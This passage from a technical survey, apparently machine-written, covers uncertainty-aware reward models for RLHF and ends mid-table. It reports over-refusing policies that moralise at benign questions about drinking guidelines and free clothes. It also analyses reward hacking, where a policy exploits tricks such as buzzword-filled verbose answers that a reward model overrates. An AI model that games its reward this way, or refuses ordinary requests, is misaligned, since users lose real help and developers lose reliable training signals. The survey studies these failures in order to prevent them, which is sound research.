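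Sample answers from the end of training, long after the Bradley–Terry policy had peaked, show its decline. When asked how much alcohol one can drink per day, the Bradley–Terry policy replied that the question "directly violates fundamental principles of personal responsibility", while the PURM policy described common guidelines. When asked how to get free clothes, the Bradley–Terry policy lectured on morality, while the PURM policy suggested thrift stores. These examples exaggerate the practical difference, because a developer who monitored quality would have stopped training earlier. But the PURM policy also reached a higher peak, and stopping the Bradley–Terry policy's training early would not remove that advantage.

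The results depend heavily on the penalty weight λ. With λ = 0, the policy did slightly better than with the ordinary reward model, so a small part of the gain does not depend on the uncertainty. With λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The reported overlaps during training were roughly 0.04 to 0.14, so the penalty at λ = 100 is 4 to 14 points, while rewards reached about 12. At the chosen value of λ = 10, the penalty is 0.4 to 1.4 points.

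The model used to score quality was trained on the other half of the same datasets, so it could make the same errors as the reward models, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with their evaluator. Some reward hacking may therefore have gone unnoticed.

### An inflated reward can look certain

The overlap score has a flaw that matters most in reinforcement learning: it falls as a response's mean moves away from the rest, whatever the reason for the move. Suppose the means of the earlier responses follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and each reward distribution has a standard deviation of 0.15. The average overlap among them is then about 0.11, within the range that Sun and colleagues observed during PPO. A new response has the following overlap with them:

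| Mean of the new response | Standard deviation 0.15 | Standard deviation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.148 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.181 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Within a row, the wider distribution has the larger overlap, as intended, but the overlap varies much more between rows. Suppose the policy finds a trick that the reward model overrates, and the resulting response has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With λ = 10, its penalty is 0.06 points. An ordinary response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a quarter as large, loses 1.5 points. The penalty therefore increases the overrated response's advantage from 6 points to 7.4.

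This follows from the definition, since Sun and colleagues intend a distribution far from all others to count as certain. Their reasoning makes sense for ranking, because noise will not change the order if one reward is clearly above the rest. In reward hacking, however, the mean itself is wrong. A standard deviation that grows on unfamiliar responses would signal this error, but dividing it by the distance to other rewards weakens the signal when the reward is most inflated.

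This effect may explain why the uncertainty dropped sharply between steps 200 and 300, while the reward rose quickly. Sun and colleagues interpret this pattern as the discovery of an effective strategy. But when rewards rise quickly, new responses score above most of the earlier ones in the comparison set, so the overlap falls whether or not the strategy is good. Over the whole run, the uncertainty rose and then declined, so it did not provide an increasing warning as training approached the point where quality fell.

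A moderate penalty still did better than no penalty in the PPO experiment. The score penalizes wide distributions among responses with similar means, but it also makes average rewards less attractive and outlying ones more attractive. The experiment does not separate these effects.

### Whether one variance can measure ignorance

Even with the correct loss and a better score, a variance output may not measure a lack of data. Suppose a developer collects ten times as many votes on the same pairs and the vote shares stay the same. The average loss is then the same function, so the same means and standard deviations minimize it. Uncertainty due to a lack of data should shrink with the extra votes, as it does in the Bayesian linear head, but the optimal variance does not change. It describes noise in the choices, and *RewardUQ* accordingly classifies Gaussian noise in the reward as aleatoric.

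As with the DPL models, nothing in training makes the variance large on unfamiliar inputs, and a policy optimized against the reward model tends to find overrated responses with small variance. Hahami and colleagues conclude that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty, and they recommend computing the variance from an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer.

Comparisons also give little information about the variance as a measure of noise. A vote share of 70% fits a mean difference of 0.85 with no spread, a difference of 1 with a standard deviation of about 1, or a difference of 2 with a standard deviation of about 3.4. Other responses to the same prompt can narrow this down, but PURM needs more of them than the Thurstone model does. PURM's logistic noise fixes the scale of the rewards, so n responses have 2n − 1 unknowns instead of 2n − 2. PURM therefore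 needs at least five responses, with many raters comparing all ten pairs, to have at least as many vote shares as unknowns.

More flexible distributions do not avoid the problem. *PRISM* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of several. The separate Gaussians are meant to capture conflicting preferences, while their variances capture uncertainty and reduce the influence of unreliable rewards in training. The paper reports better accuracy than single-score models and less reward hacking. But PRISM also learns from pairwise comparisons, which must contain enough information to distinguish conflicting preferences from high variance.

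### Putting an ensemble's spread into the likelihood

If one model's variance can't measure ignorance, the loss might use the disagreement among several models instead. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) does this for drones with a method called Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC). Five small networks each predict a reward for every moment of a flight. The mean and standard deviation of their predictions define a Gaussian at each moment, and summing the means and variances over a 1.25-second clip gives a Gaussian for the whole clip. Thurstone's formula then converts the Gaussians of two clips into the probability of choosing one over the other.

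Adding the variances assumes that the networks' disagreement at one moment is independent of their disagreement at the next. But the same five networks score every moment, so one that overrates a maneuver will probably do so throughout. For 50 moments with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, the total has a standard deviation of 0.35 if the errors are independent and 2.5 if they are perfectly correlated. Summing each network's scores before measuring the spread across networks would avoid the assumption.

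Training on this loss can make the members collapse to identical predictions. Merk and colleagues counter this with an extra term, $(\bar s - 0.05)^2$, where $\bar s$ is the average standard deviation over the training data. This term also holds the members' average disagreement near 0.05 however many labels are added. The average spread therefore does not show how much the ensemble has learned overall, and only differences in spread between situations can be informative. Those differences are not purely epistemic, because the members can lower the loss on contradictory labels by disagreeing more.

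A second safeguard is to reset the worst member before each round of training. Every member predicts the newest labels, and the one with the worst predictions starts again from random weights. This removes weak members and restores some variety.

REC also differs from PURM in rewarding uncertainty instead of penalizing it. The policy receives the ensemble's average reward plus a bonus, which is the absolute value of a random draw with the ensemble's standard deviation. The bonus averages 0.8 times that standard deviation. It makes sense because people keep labeling new flights during training, so visits to uncertain regions lead to labels that correct the reward. PURM's reward model is fixed when PPO begins, so a policy that sought out uncertain responses would only find more of the model's errors.

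In simulation, the task was a continuous powerloop, a repeated vertical loop. A hand-written reward function supplied 1,000 preference labels and also scored the final policies. The baseline, Preference PPO, uses the Bradley–Terry loss. Merk and colleagues added the parts of REC one at a time, and tested them on a simulated walking task as well, with three random seeds each:

| Method | Powerloop | Walking |
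|---|---|---|
| PPO on the hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Preference PPO | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| + Gaussian choice likelihood | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| + exploration bonus | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 55 |
| + resetting (complete REC) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

REC reached 88% of the score of the policy trained on the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for Preference PPO. With three seeds and such large deviations, the difference between them on the powerloop is only about 1.4 standard errors. Merk and colleagues credit the likelihood and the bonus with the largest gains. That holds for walking, but on the powerloop the bonus lowered the score and resetting more than doubled it. They did not test resetting without the likelihood and the bonus, so its success there is not evidence for the Gaussian likelihood.

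A human annotator also provided 1,000 valid judgments for training, and labeling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, these judgments agreed with the hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time, even though the annotator had designed that reward. The resulting policy flew the powerloop on a real 220-gram drone without further training, and another policy learned a vertical figure-eight from human preferences alone. The Preference PPO policy also flew the powerloop on the real drone, so the flights confirm that policies learned from preferences transfer from simulation, but they do not show a benefit from modeling uncertainty.

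## Reward distributions learned from numerical ratings

Comparisons show which of two responses a rater prefers, but not which response caused a disagreement between raters. Ratings on a fixed scale can show this. Suppose raters score the two necklace answers from 0 to 4. If everyone gives the short answer a 2, but half give the long answer a 4 and half give it a 0, they disagree about the long answer.

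Ratings also have no arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts, so predicted ratings can be compared across prompts, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*.

To measure how much the extra information helps, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the distribution of individual ratings in HelpSteer2. They flagged a response as disputed when the model gave high probability to both the lowest and the highest rating. The AUROC for finding pairs with strong disagreement was 0.648, compared with 0.573 and 0.582 for two mean-and-variance models trained on preferences derived from the same ratings, and about 0.48 for single-score models. The rating model was slightly less accurate at predicting which response a rater would prefer, at 65.9% against 68.4% for the better mean-and-variance model. Some of its advantage in finding disputes may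 come from its five free probabilities, which, unlike a Gaussian, can form two peaks.

### The price of consistent ratings

Ratings are expensive to collect. For the original *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, about 200 annotators scored responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, with an average of 3.41 per response, but their agreement was low at first. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence.

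Wang, Dong and colleagues raised these figures to 0.791 and 0.428. They clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, kept only the three closest ratings of each response, and dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In the process, they discarded about half of all annotations.

This cleaning helps a model that predicts one score, but it removes much of the disagreement between raters that a reward distribution is supposed to represent. Suppose five raters give a response 0, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The standard deviation is 1.36, but it falls to 0.47 if only the three closest ratings (2, 3 and 3, or 3, 3 and 4) are kept. The first public version of HelpSteer2 had even less information about disagreement, because it contained only one aggregated score per response. A model trained on that version can learn a variance only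 from differences in score between responses that the network represents similarly.

Raters also use the same scale differently. A lenient rater who gives every response an extra point widens every distribution, even if they agree with the other raters about which responses are better. The extra point cancels out when that rater compares two responses.

A five-point scale is also coarse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences for the same responses, and annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Ratings were still at least as good as preferences for training a model to rank responses. With a 70-billion-parameter backbone, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 92.7% for one that gave strong preferences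 more weight. Training on ratings first and preferences second gave the best result, 94.1%.

### A Gaussian for each attribute

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a reward model called URM on HelpSteer2. URM outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of the five attributes. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, and the uncertainty is the sum of the five variances. Adding the variances assumes that the attributes' errors are independent, but a rater who overlooks a factual mistake will probably overrate both correctness and helpfulness. If two errors each have variance 1 and are perfectly correlated, their sum has variance 4, not 2.

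They compared two losses. The first draws a score from the Gaussian with the pathwise method and takes its squared distance from the rating R. The second is the negative log-likelihood of the rating. On average, and up to a constant, these are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} = (\mu-R)^2 + s^2, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{lik}} = \log s + \frac{(\mu-R)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The regression loss always falls when s falls, whatever the ratings are. (The printed code for PURM has the same defect.) For the five ratings above, with μ at their mean of 2.4, the average losses are:

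| Standard deviation s | Regression | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 89.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 2.99 |
| 1.36 | 3.69 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10.84 | 1.20 |

The likelihood loss is smallest at the true spread of 1.36, and the regression loss at zero. Lou and colleagues derive this shrinkage and report that s fell to about 0.01 under regression but stayed at a reasonable size under the likelihood loss.

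Regression nevertheless ranked responses better. The table gives RewardBench scores for models that start from two existing Bradley–Terry reward models, both with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | From Skywork-RM | From FsfairX-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single score per attribute | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| URM, regression | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |
| URM, likelihood | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |

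Most of the improvement over FsfairX-RM comes from training on HelpSteer2's ratings. A model with single scores gains 3.9 points, and regression with sampling adds another 1.6. Lou and colleagues credit the sampling noise with making the model more robust, but by the end of training the noise is only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 4. Another possible cause is that the regression version averages the weights of two separately trained models, which improved its score significantly, while the likelihood version is a single model.

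The likelihood's gradient in μ is $(\mu-R)/s^2$, which may explain its lower ranking accuracy. The model can reduce the loss on a difficult response by widening s, and that response then has less influence on the mean. A developer who wants both good rankings and a usable variance may need to train the two separately. Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version for all their work on uncertainty.

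URME, an ensemble of three URMs trained with different seeds, measures epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between any two members' rewards. If the members score a response at 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0, the uncertainty is 0.9. A second measure is the largest variance that any member predicts.

Both measures were much higher on multiplication problems, which stood in for unfamiliar inputs, than on ordinary chat. This is weak evidence that the measures detect a lack of knowledge. The appendix lists three problems, such as 233 × 6124, each answered correctly with a bare number. The chat examples came from the training data, and the researchers chose ones with consistent ratings. The higher values could instead be a reaction to very short, purely numerical text.

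In a test closer to practical use, Lou and colleagues took 2,000 held-out prompts and discarded every pair in which either response's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Stricter thresholds gave higher accuracy on the remaining pairs, both for URM's variance and for URME's reward gap. The paper presents this result as curves and does not compare it with discarding pairs whose two rewards are close, which needs no variance. In PPO, the policy had a 60.2% win rate against its starting model without an uncertainty penalty, and penalizing responses above an uncertainty threshold raised that rate.

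### Quantiles and the pinball loss

A Gaussian has one peak and is symmetric, so it fits the ratings 0, 2, 3, 3 and 4 poorly. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicts quantiles instead. The quantile at level τ is the value that a share τ of ratings falls below. For a rating y and a predicted quantile q, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y-q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & y < q.\end{cases}$$

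At τ = 0.1, a prediction that is one point too high costs 0.9 and one that is one point too low costs 0.1, which pulls the prediction down. The total loss over the five ratings is:

| Prediction q | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The best predictions are 0, 3 and 4. In general, a small increase in q raises the loss by (1 − τ) per unit of increase for each rating below q and lowers it by τ per unit for each rating above q. The two effects balance when a share τ of the ratings lies below q.

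Dorka averages the quantiles to get one reward. With levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the best predictions are the five ratings themselves, so their average is the mean rating, 2.4. A cautious developer could instead use the lowest quantile, 0, as the reward. A response that everyone rates 2 would then get a higher reward than this one, despite having a lower mean.

Dorka's own cautious score is less extreme. It averages an exponential utility, $-e^{-\lambda r}$, over all the quantiles, which gives low values more weight. With λ = 1, the five ratings are worth as much as a guaranteed rating of 1.38, so the response that everyone rates 2 still scores higher. With λ = 0.1, they are worth 2.30, so the response that everyone rates 2 scores lower. For Gaussian rewards, this score ranks responses by the mean minus λ/2 times the variance.

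The full model has a frozen 8-billion-parameter backbone and predicts 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes from eight datasets. A small gating network computes attribute weights $g_m$ from the prompt, and the final quantile at each level is the weighted sum $\sum_m g_m Q_m(\tau)$. Averaging quantiles this way does not produce a mixture distribution, although the paper calls the result one. If one attribute is certainly 0.2, another is certainly 0.8, and both have weight one half, a mixture would have peaks at 0.2 and 0.8, but averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every level. The final distribution therefore keeps the spread within attributes but loses the conflict between them. Much of that spread cannot be disagreement about a single response, because among the eight datasets, HelpSteer has one annotator per response and UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4.

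On RewardBench, the quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one value per attribute, scored 90.8, and the Bradley–Terry model that supplied the backbone scored 83.6. So nearly all of the gain over the Bradley–Terry model comes from attribute ratings and gating, and the remaining 0.4 points have no error bars.

Dorka also trained one policy on the average reward and another on the exponential utility. The second policy had higher predicted rewards at the five lowest quantile levels and a similar average. The quantile model used to train both policies also scored them, so the experiment shows that the second policy learned its objective, but not that people would see fewer terrible answers.

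### Conformal intervals for rewards

The interval between a network's predicted 5% and 95% quantiles is not guaranteed to contain 90% of new ratings. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to correct the interval. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version. It computes the absolute error of each prediction on n held-out ratings and sorts the errors in increasing order. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, each new interval is the prediction plus or minus the error with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. With 99 held-out ratings and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.3, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.3.

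The error on a new rating from the same source is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however inaccurate the network is, because a less accurate network gets wider intervals.

However, intervals of constant width don't show which responses are more uncertain. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) combined conformal prediction with predicted quantiles so that the width varies with the input. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reward models in a method called UARM. UARM trains a single network with the pinball loss to predict K + 1 quantiles of the rating, and uses the median as the reward. The quantiles divide the scale into K segments, each with a predicted probability of 1/K.

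For each held-out response, UARM finds the shortest run of m adjacent segments for every m and records the smallest m whose run contains the actual rating. With K = 20 segments, 18 would cover 90% of ratings if the quantiles were exact. Suppose that on 99 held-out responses, 18 segments are enough for only 85 ratings and 19 are enough for 92. The 90th smallest count is then 19, so the interval for each new response is its shortest run of 19 segments. The interval is wider when the network's quantiles are farther apart.

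The proof requires the runs to be nested, meaning that each longer run contains the shorter ones. This can fail if the distribution has two peaks, most obviously when raters are divided. If the shortest run of three segments lies on one peak and the shortest run of five lies on the other, a rating on the first peak has a recorded count of three, but an interval of five segments misses it. Pan and colleagues list a single peak as a condition only for their stronger guarantee about individual responses, but their proof of average coverage also uses nesting. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) avoids the problem by starting from the shortest segment and adding neighbouring ones, so its intervals are always nested.

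Valid intervals can still be too wide to use. Sheng and colleagues built 90% intervals for GPT-4o mini's ratings of text on a scale from 1 to 5, a range of four points. For the coherence of summaries, conformalized quantile regression covered 93% of human ratings with intervals that averaged 2.87 points wide. On four reasoning datasets with about 200 examples each, the average widths were between 3.04 and 3.82 points.

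### From interval width to GRPO weights

GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, so one overrated response can distort the advantages of all the others. In an example by Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief practical tip. Of four answers, a good short one scores 8 and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The mean score is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66.

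UARM converts the interval width $\varphi_i$ into a noise variance $v_i$ and subtracts the average noise $\bar v$ from the group's reward variance V to estimate the real variation S:

$$v_i = \left(\frac{\varphi_i}{1.645}\right)^2, \qquad S = \max(0,\,V-\bar v)+\zeta, \qquad \tilde A_i = \frac{S}{S+v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sqrt S}.$$

The constant 1.645 applies to 90% intervals, and ζ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the long answer's interval is 16.45 points wide and the other three are 3.29 points wide. The noise variance is then 100 for the long answer and 4 for each of the others, an average of 28. The advantages in the example imply V ≈ 44, so S is about 16. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.38, as intended, but the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.20.

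The reweighting shrinks advantages but can't change their sign, because the mean $\bar r$ is still unweighted. Weighting the mean by $1/v_i$ as well would lower it to about 5.5 and make the good answer's advantage positive.

The noise formula also overestimates the noise. A Gaussian's 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so dividing the full width by 1.645 doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the estimated variance. If the actual noise exceeds a quarter of the group's variance, the estimate of real variation is zero, and the group has almost no effect on the policy.

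The interval predicts where one person's rating will fall, so it should be wide for the long necklace answer even if the model was trained on thousands of ratings of such answers and estimates their median exactly. The weights therefore reduce the influence of responses that raters disagree about, as well as those whose median rating is poorly estimated.

### The UARM benchmark

Pan and colleagues' experiments test the reward model alone and include no policy training, although the abstract claims less reward hacking. They used helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and severity levels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses. Every method ranked the test responses by its own uncertainty, and the researchers measured the prediction error on the more certain half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain:

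| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Plain conformal prediction | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| CLEAR | 0.521 | 0.770 | 0.940 |
| MCNF | 0.527 | 0.769 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

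The dropout method runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. CLEAR calibrates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, and MCNF learns a flexible distribution with a normalizing flow. UARM was best on all three datasets and also had the lowest squared and absolute errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.042 for the next best method.

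The lead on HelpSteer is only 0.016. Plain conformal prediction beat the random half by 0.021, even though it normally gives every response the same interval width and so can't rank them. Differences this small may therefore come from chance or details of training.

The methods differ in their predictions as well as their uncertainty estimates, and the results do not include errors on the full test sets, which would help separate the two effects. The variance of the ratings in the selected half also differs between methods. On HelpSteer, the reported R² and squared errors imply a variance of about 0.85 for UARM and 0.69 for dropout. UARM's squared error on its half was 11% lower than dropout's, a smaller advantage than R² suggests.

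The experiments show that narrow intervals go with small errors, but none of the three measures is coverage, so the experiments do not show whether the 90% intervals contained 90% of the ratings.

### When the policy changes

The coverage guarantee assumes that the held-out responses and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. It also holds only on average across responses. Suppose 90% of the held-out responses are of a familiar kind, whose intervals cover 95% of ratings, and 10% are of an unusual kind, whose intervals cover 45%. Average coverage is then 90%. If training shifts the policy toward unusual responses because they earn high rewards, and they come to make up half of its output, coverage drops to 70% even though the reward model and its intervals have not changed.

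*C-GRPO* (2026), which builds conformal sets of answers, states its coverage guarantee for a fixed policy. If the policy changes, the bound on lost coverage grows in proportion to the total variation distance, the share of probability that has moved. In the example, this share is 40% and the loss is 20 points. Reinforcement learning is meant to change the policy, so the bound weakens as training proceeds. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make their intervals unreliable.

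Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for this by weighting each held-out response by how likely the new policy is to produce it, relative to the old one. In the example, unusual responses would get a weight of 5 and familiar ones 0.56. *Range-GRPO* (2026) notes that UARM makes no such correction, and uses a weighted method for its own reward intervals. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the weights as hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, which has limited practical use. The probability of a text is a product over hundreds of tokens, so a few held-out responses can get nearly all the weight. And if the policy learns a trick that appears in none of the held-out responses, reweighting them cannot account for it. New ratings of the current policy's responses would restore the guarantee until further training changes the policy.

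## Using uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect

New human labels keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, but they take a long time to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that one person working full-time would need more than four years to compare 100,000 pairs of summaries, at five minutes per pair. Active learning aims to reduce labeling time by using the model's uncertainty to choose which pairs people compare.

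### Voting on robot movements

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents in simulated robotics tasks and Atari games using human comparisons between short clips of behavior. They sampled many pairs of clips, used each reward predictor in an ensemble to predict the winner of each pair, and asked people to compare the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives this variance as v(1 − v), where v is the share of ensemble members that predict clip A will win. A 3–2 split among five members scores 0.24, and a unanimous prediction scores zero.

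By Gleave and Irving's count, disagreement sampling improved learning in about three quarters of the tasks. It made learning worse in some of the others, and Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), which used simulated robots, disagreement sampling helped in some tasks, most clearly in opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

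### No gain over random choice in language models

Gleave and Irving tested the idea on language reward models with human labels. They started with 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries and hid the labels. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained model, which had 417 million parameters, with its own random final layer. For each member, each label was equally likely to count double or not at all, so the members learned from different samples of the data.

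Three rules for selecting comparisons did not do significantly better than random choice over five seeds. The first selected the comparison with the least confident prediction, the second selected the one with the largest variance between the ensemble members' predicted probabilities, and the third selected the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest.

To find out why, they trained a separate model on all the human labels and used it to simulate the rater. This gave them the true probability of each simulated choice, so they could measure the ensemble's error. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and that error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's averaged probabilities were well calibrated, even though disagreement only weakly indicated where they were wrong.

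Gleave and Irving attribute this to the similarity of ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model. There may also have been little to gain from choosing comparisons carefully on this task, because even with all the labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 62% of test pairs, 12 percentage points better than guessing.

### Which answers carry information

They also suspect that the least-confident rule failed because it picks comparisons on which people's choices are close to random. The split of total uncertainty into mutual information and average entropy shows the problem. Take an ensemble of two members, equally plausible so far, and four possible questions:

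| Question | Probability of A, by member | Total entropy | Variance of votes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold or silver necklace | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-tie | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| Quechua prompt | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.673 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| Clear winner | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.336 | 0 | 0.058 |

A developer who ranks questions by total entropy asks about the necklace first. Both members gave that answer the same probability, so the rater's choice can't make either member more plausible than the other. The Quechua question has a lower total entropy, but its answer does make one member more plausible than the other. If the rater picks A, the first member's plausibility rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If the rater picks B, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the total entropy, is the average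 size of this shift.

Counting votes is a poor substitute. The near-tie gets the highest possible vote variance although its answer is almost worthless, and the clear winner gets zero although the members disagree about how clear it is. The variance of the predicted probabilities works much better, because for small disagreements mutual information is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

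For the Quechua question this gives 0.19, close to the exact 0.205.

Gleave and Irving used the variance of probabilities and still saw no benefit, so the formula alone does not guarantee success. Its usefulness also depends on the quality of the ensemble members. If both members had learned nothing about Quechua and both predicted 0.5, the mutual information would be zero, and this case would be indistinguishable from the raters' indecision over the necklace.

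### Epistemic neural networks

Ensemble members therefore need to disagree wherever they lack data. An epistemic neural network is designed to produce this disagreement. It takes a prompt x, a response y and a randomly drawn index k, and each index gives a different plausible reward function $r(x,y\mid k)$. The variation in reward over k for a fixed prompt and response is the epistemic uncertainty.

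The simplest version, which Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) use in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, is a set of small heads on one frozen backbone, where the index selects the head. Head k starts from random weights $\theta_k^0$, and training minimizes a loss of the form

$$\mathcal L_k = \sum -\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+\mid k)-r(x,y^-\mid k)\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_k^0\rVert^2 .$$

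The first term makes the heads agree on the training comparisons. The second pulls each head towards its own initial weights, so the heads keep their random differences wherever the comparisons do not constrain them. An ordinary weight penalty would pull all the heads towards zero, and so towards one another.

Another design splits each head into two networks whose outputs are added. One has fixed random weights and acts as the prior, and the other is trained to correct it. Without data, the second network doesn't learn to cancel the random output of the first.

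Heads trained on the same labels understate the uncertainty that remains where data are plentiful. Take a linear regression with one unknown weight, λ = 1 and 99 observations with unit noise. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.10, but the heads differ by only 0.01, because they share the same label noise and differ only in what remains of their starting weights. This matters less for choosing comparisons than for error bars, because both numbers fall as data accumulate, so the least explored direction still ranks first.

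As with other multi-head ensembles, the cost is low because one pass through the backbone serves every head.

### Double Thompson sampling

Choosing comparisons by how much information they provide can waste labels, even if that information is measured perfectly. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts with high confidence that responses D and E are both bad, but gives even odds on which is worse. A label comparing them would be informative, but it would not help anyone find a good response. Christiano and colleagues wrote that one would ideally select comparisons by the expected value of the information.

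Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses uncertainty indirectly, by drawing one plausible reward function at random and acting as if it were correct. Double Thompson sampling uses such draws to choose two responses for a rater to compare. For each prompt, the policy writes N responses. The algorithm draws a reward function and takes the response that function ranks first, then keeps drawing until a reward function ranks a different response first.

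Suppose six of ten heads rank response A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first. The program selects A and B for comparison 71% of the time and almost never selects D or E. As it collects more comparisons, the heads converge on a favorite, and the program mostly compares that favorite with its remaining rivals.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this with ten heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google model, which wrote 100 responses to each prompt. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the raters. To measure progress, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the simulator compared its pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. There were four ways of choosing the two responses to label:

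- Passive choice takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favors responses that a single-score reward model rates highly.
- Infomax takes the pair with the largest variance in the predicted choice probability.
- Double Thompson sampling takes two responses that might each be the best.

Double Thompson sampling performed best on average over five seeds. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the result of passive choice with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration, the best rule Dwaracherla and colleagues found that uses no uncertainty estimate, was far behind. Infomax learned quickly at first but then fell well short, which they attribute to its selecting for information that does not help find good responses. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) follow similar reasoning in *UBP2*, a method for simulated robots. It prioritizes pairs with both a high predicted reward and a high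 uncertainty.

The team also checked whether the heads' uncertainty was meaningful. The ten heads predicted single labels no better than an ordinary reward model, but they were much better at predicting several labels jointly. Suppose two raters judge the same pair, A and B. If two heads both give A a probability of 0.5, the chance that both raters pick A is 0.25. If one head gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the chance that both raters pick A is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Joint predictions can therefore show what single predictions can't, which is whether a model distinguishes ignorance from noise.

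### Efficient Exploration at Scale

That experiment kept the language model fixed, but *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also trained the language model. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the raters. For each pair, the simulator computed a Bradley–Terry probability and sampled a choice from it. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, and labels arrived in batches of 64.

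The team at Google DeepMind compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | When training happens | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
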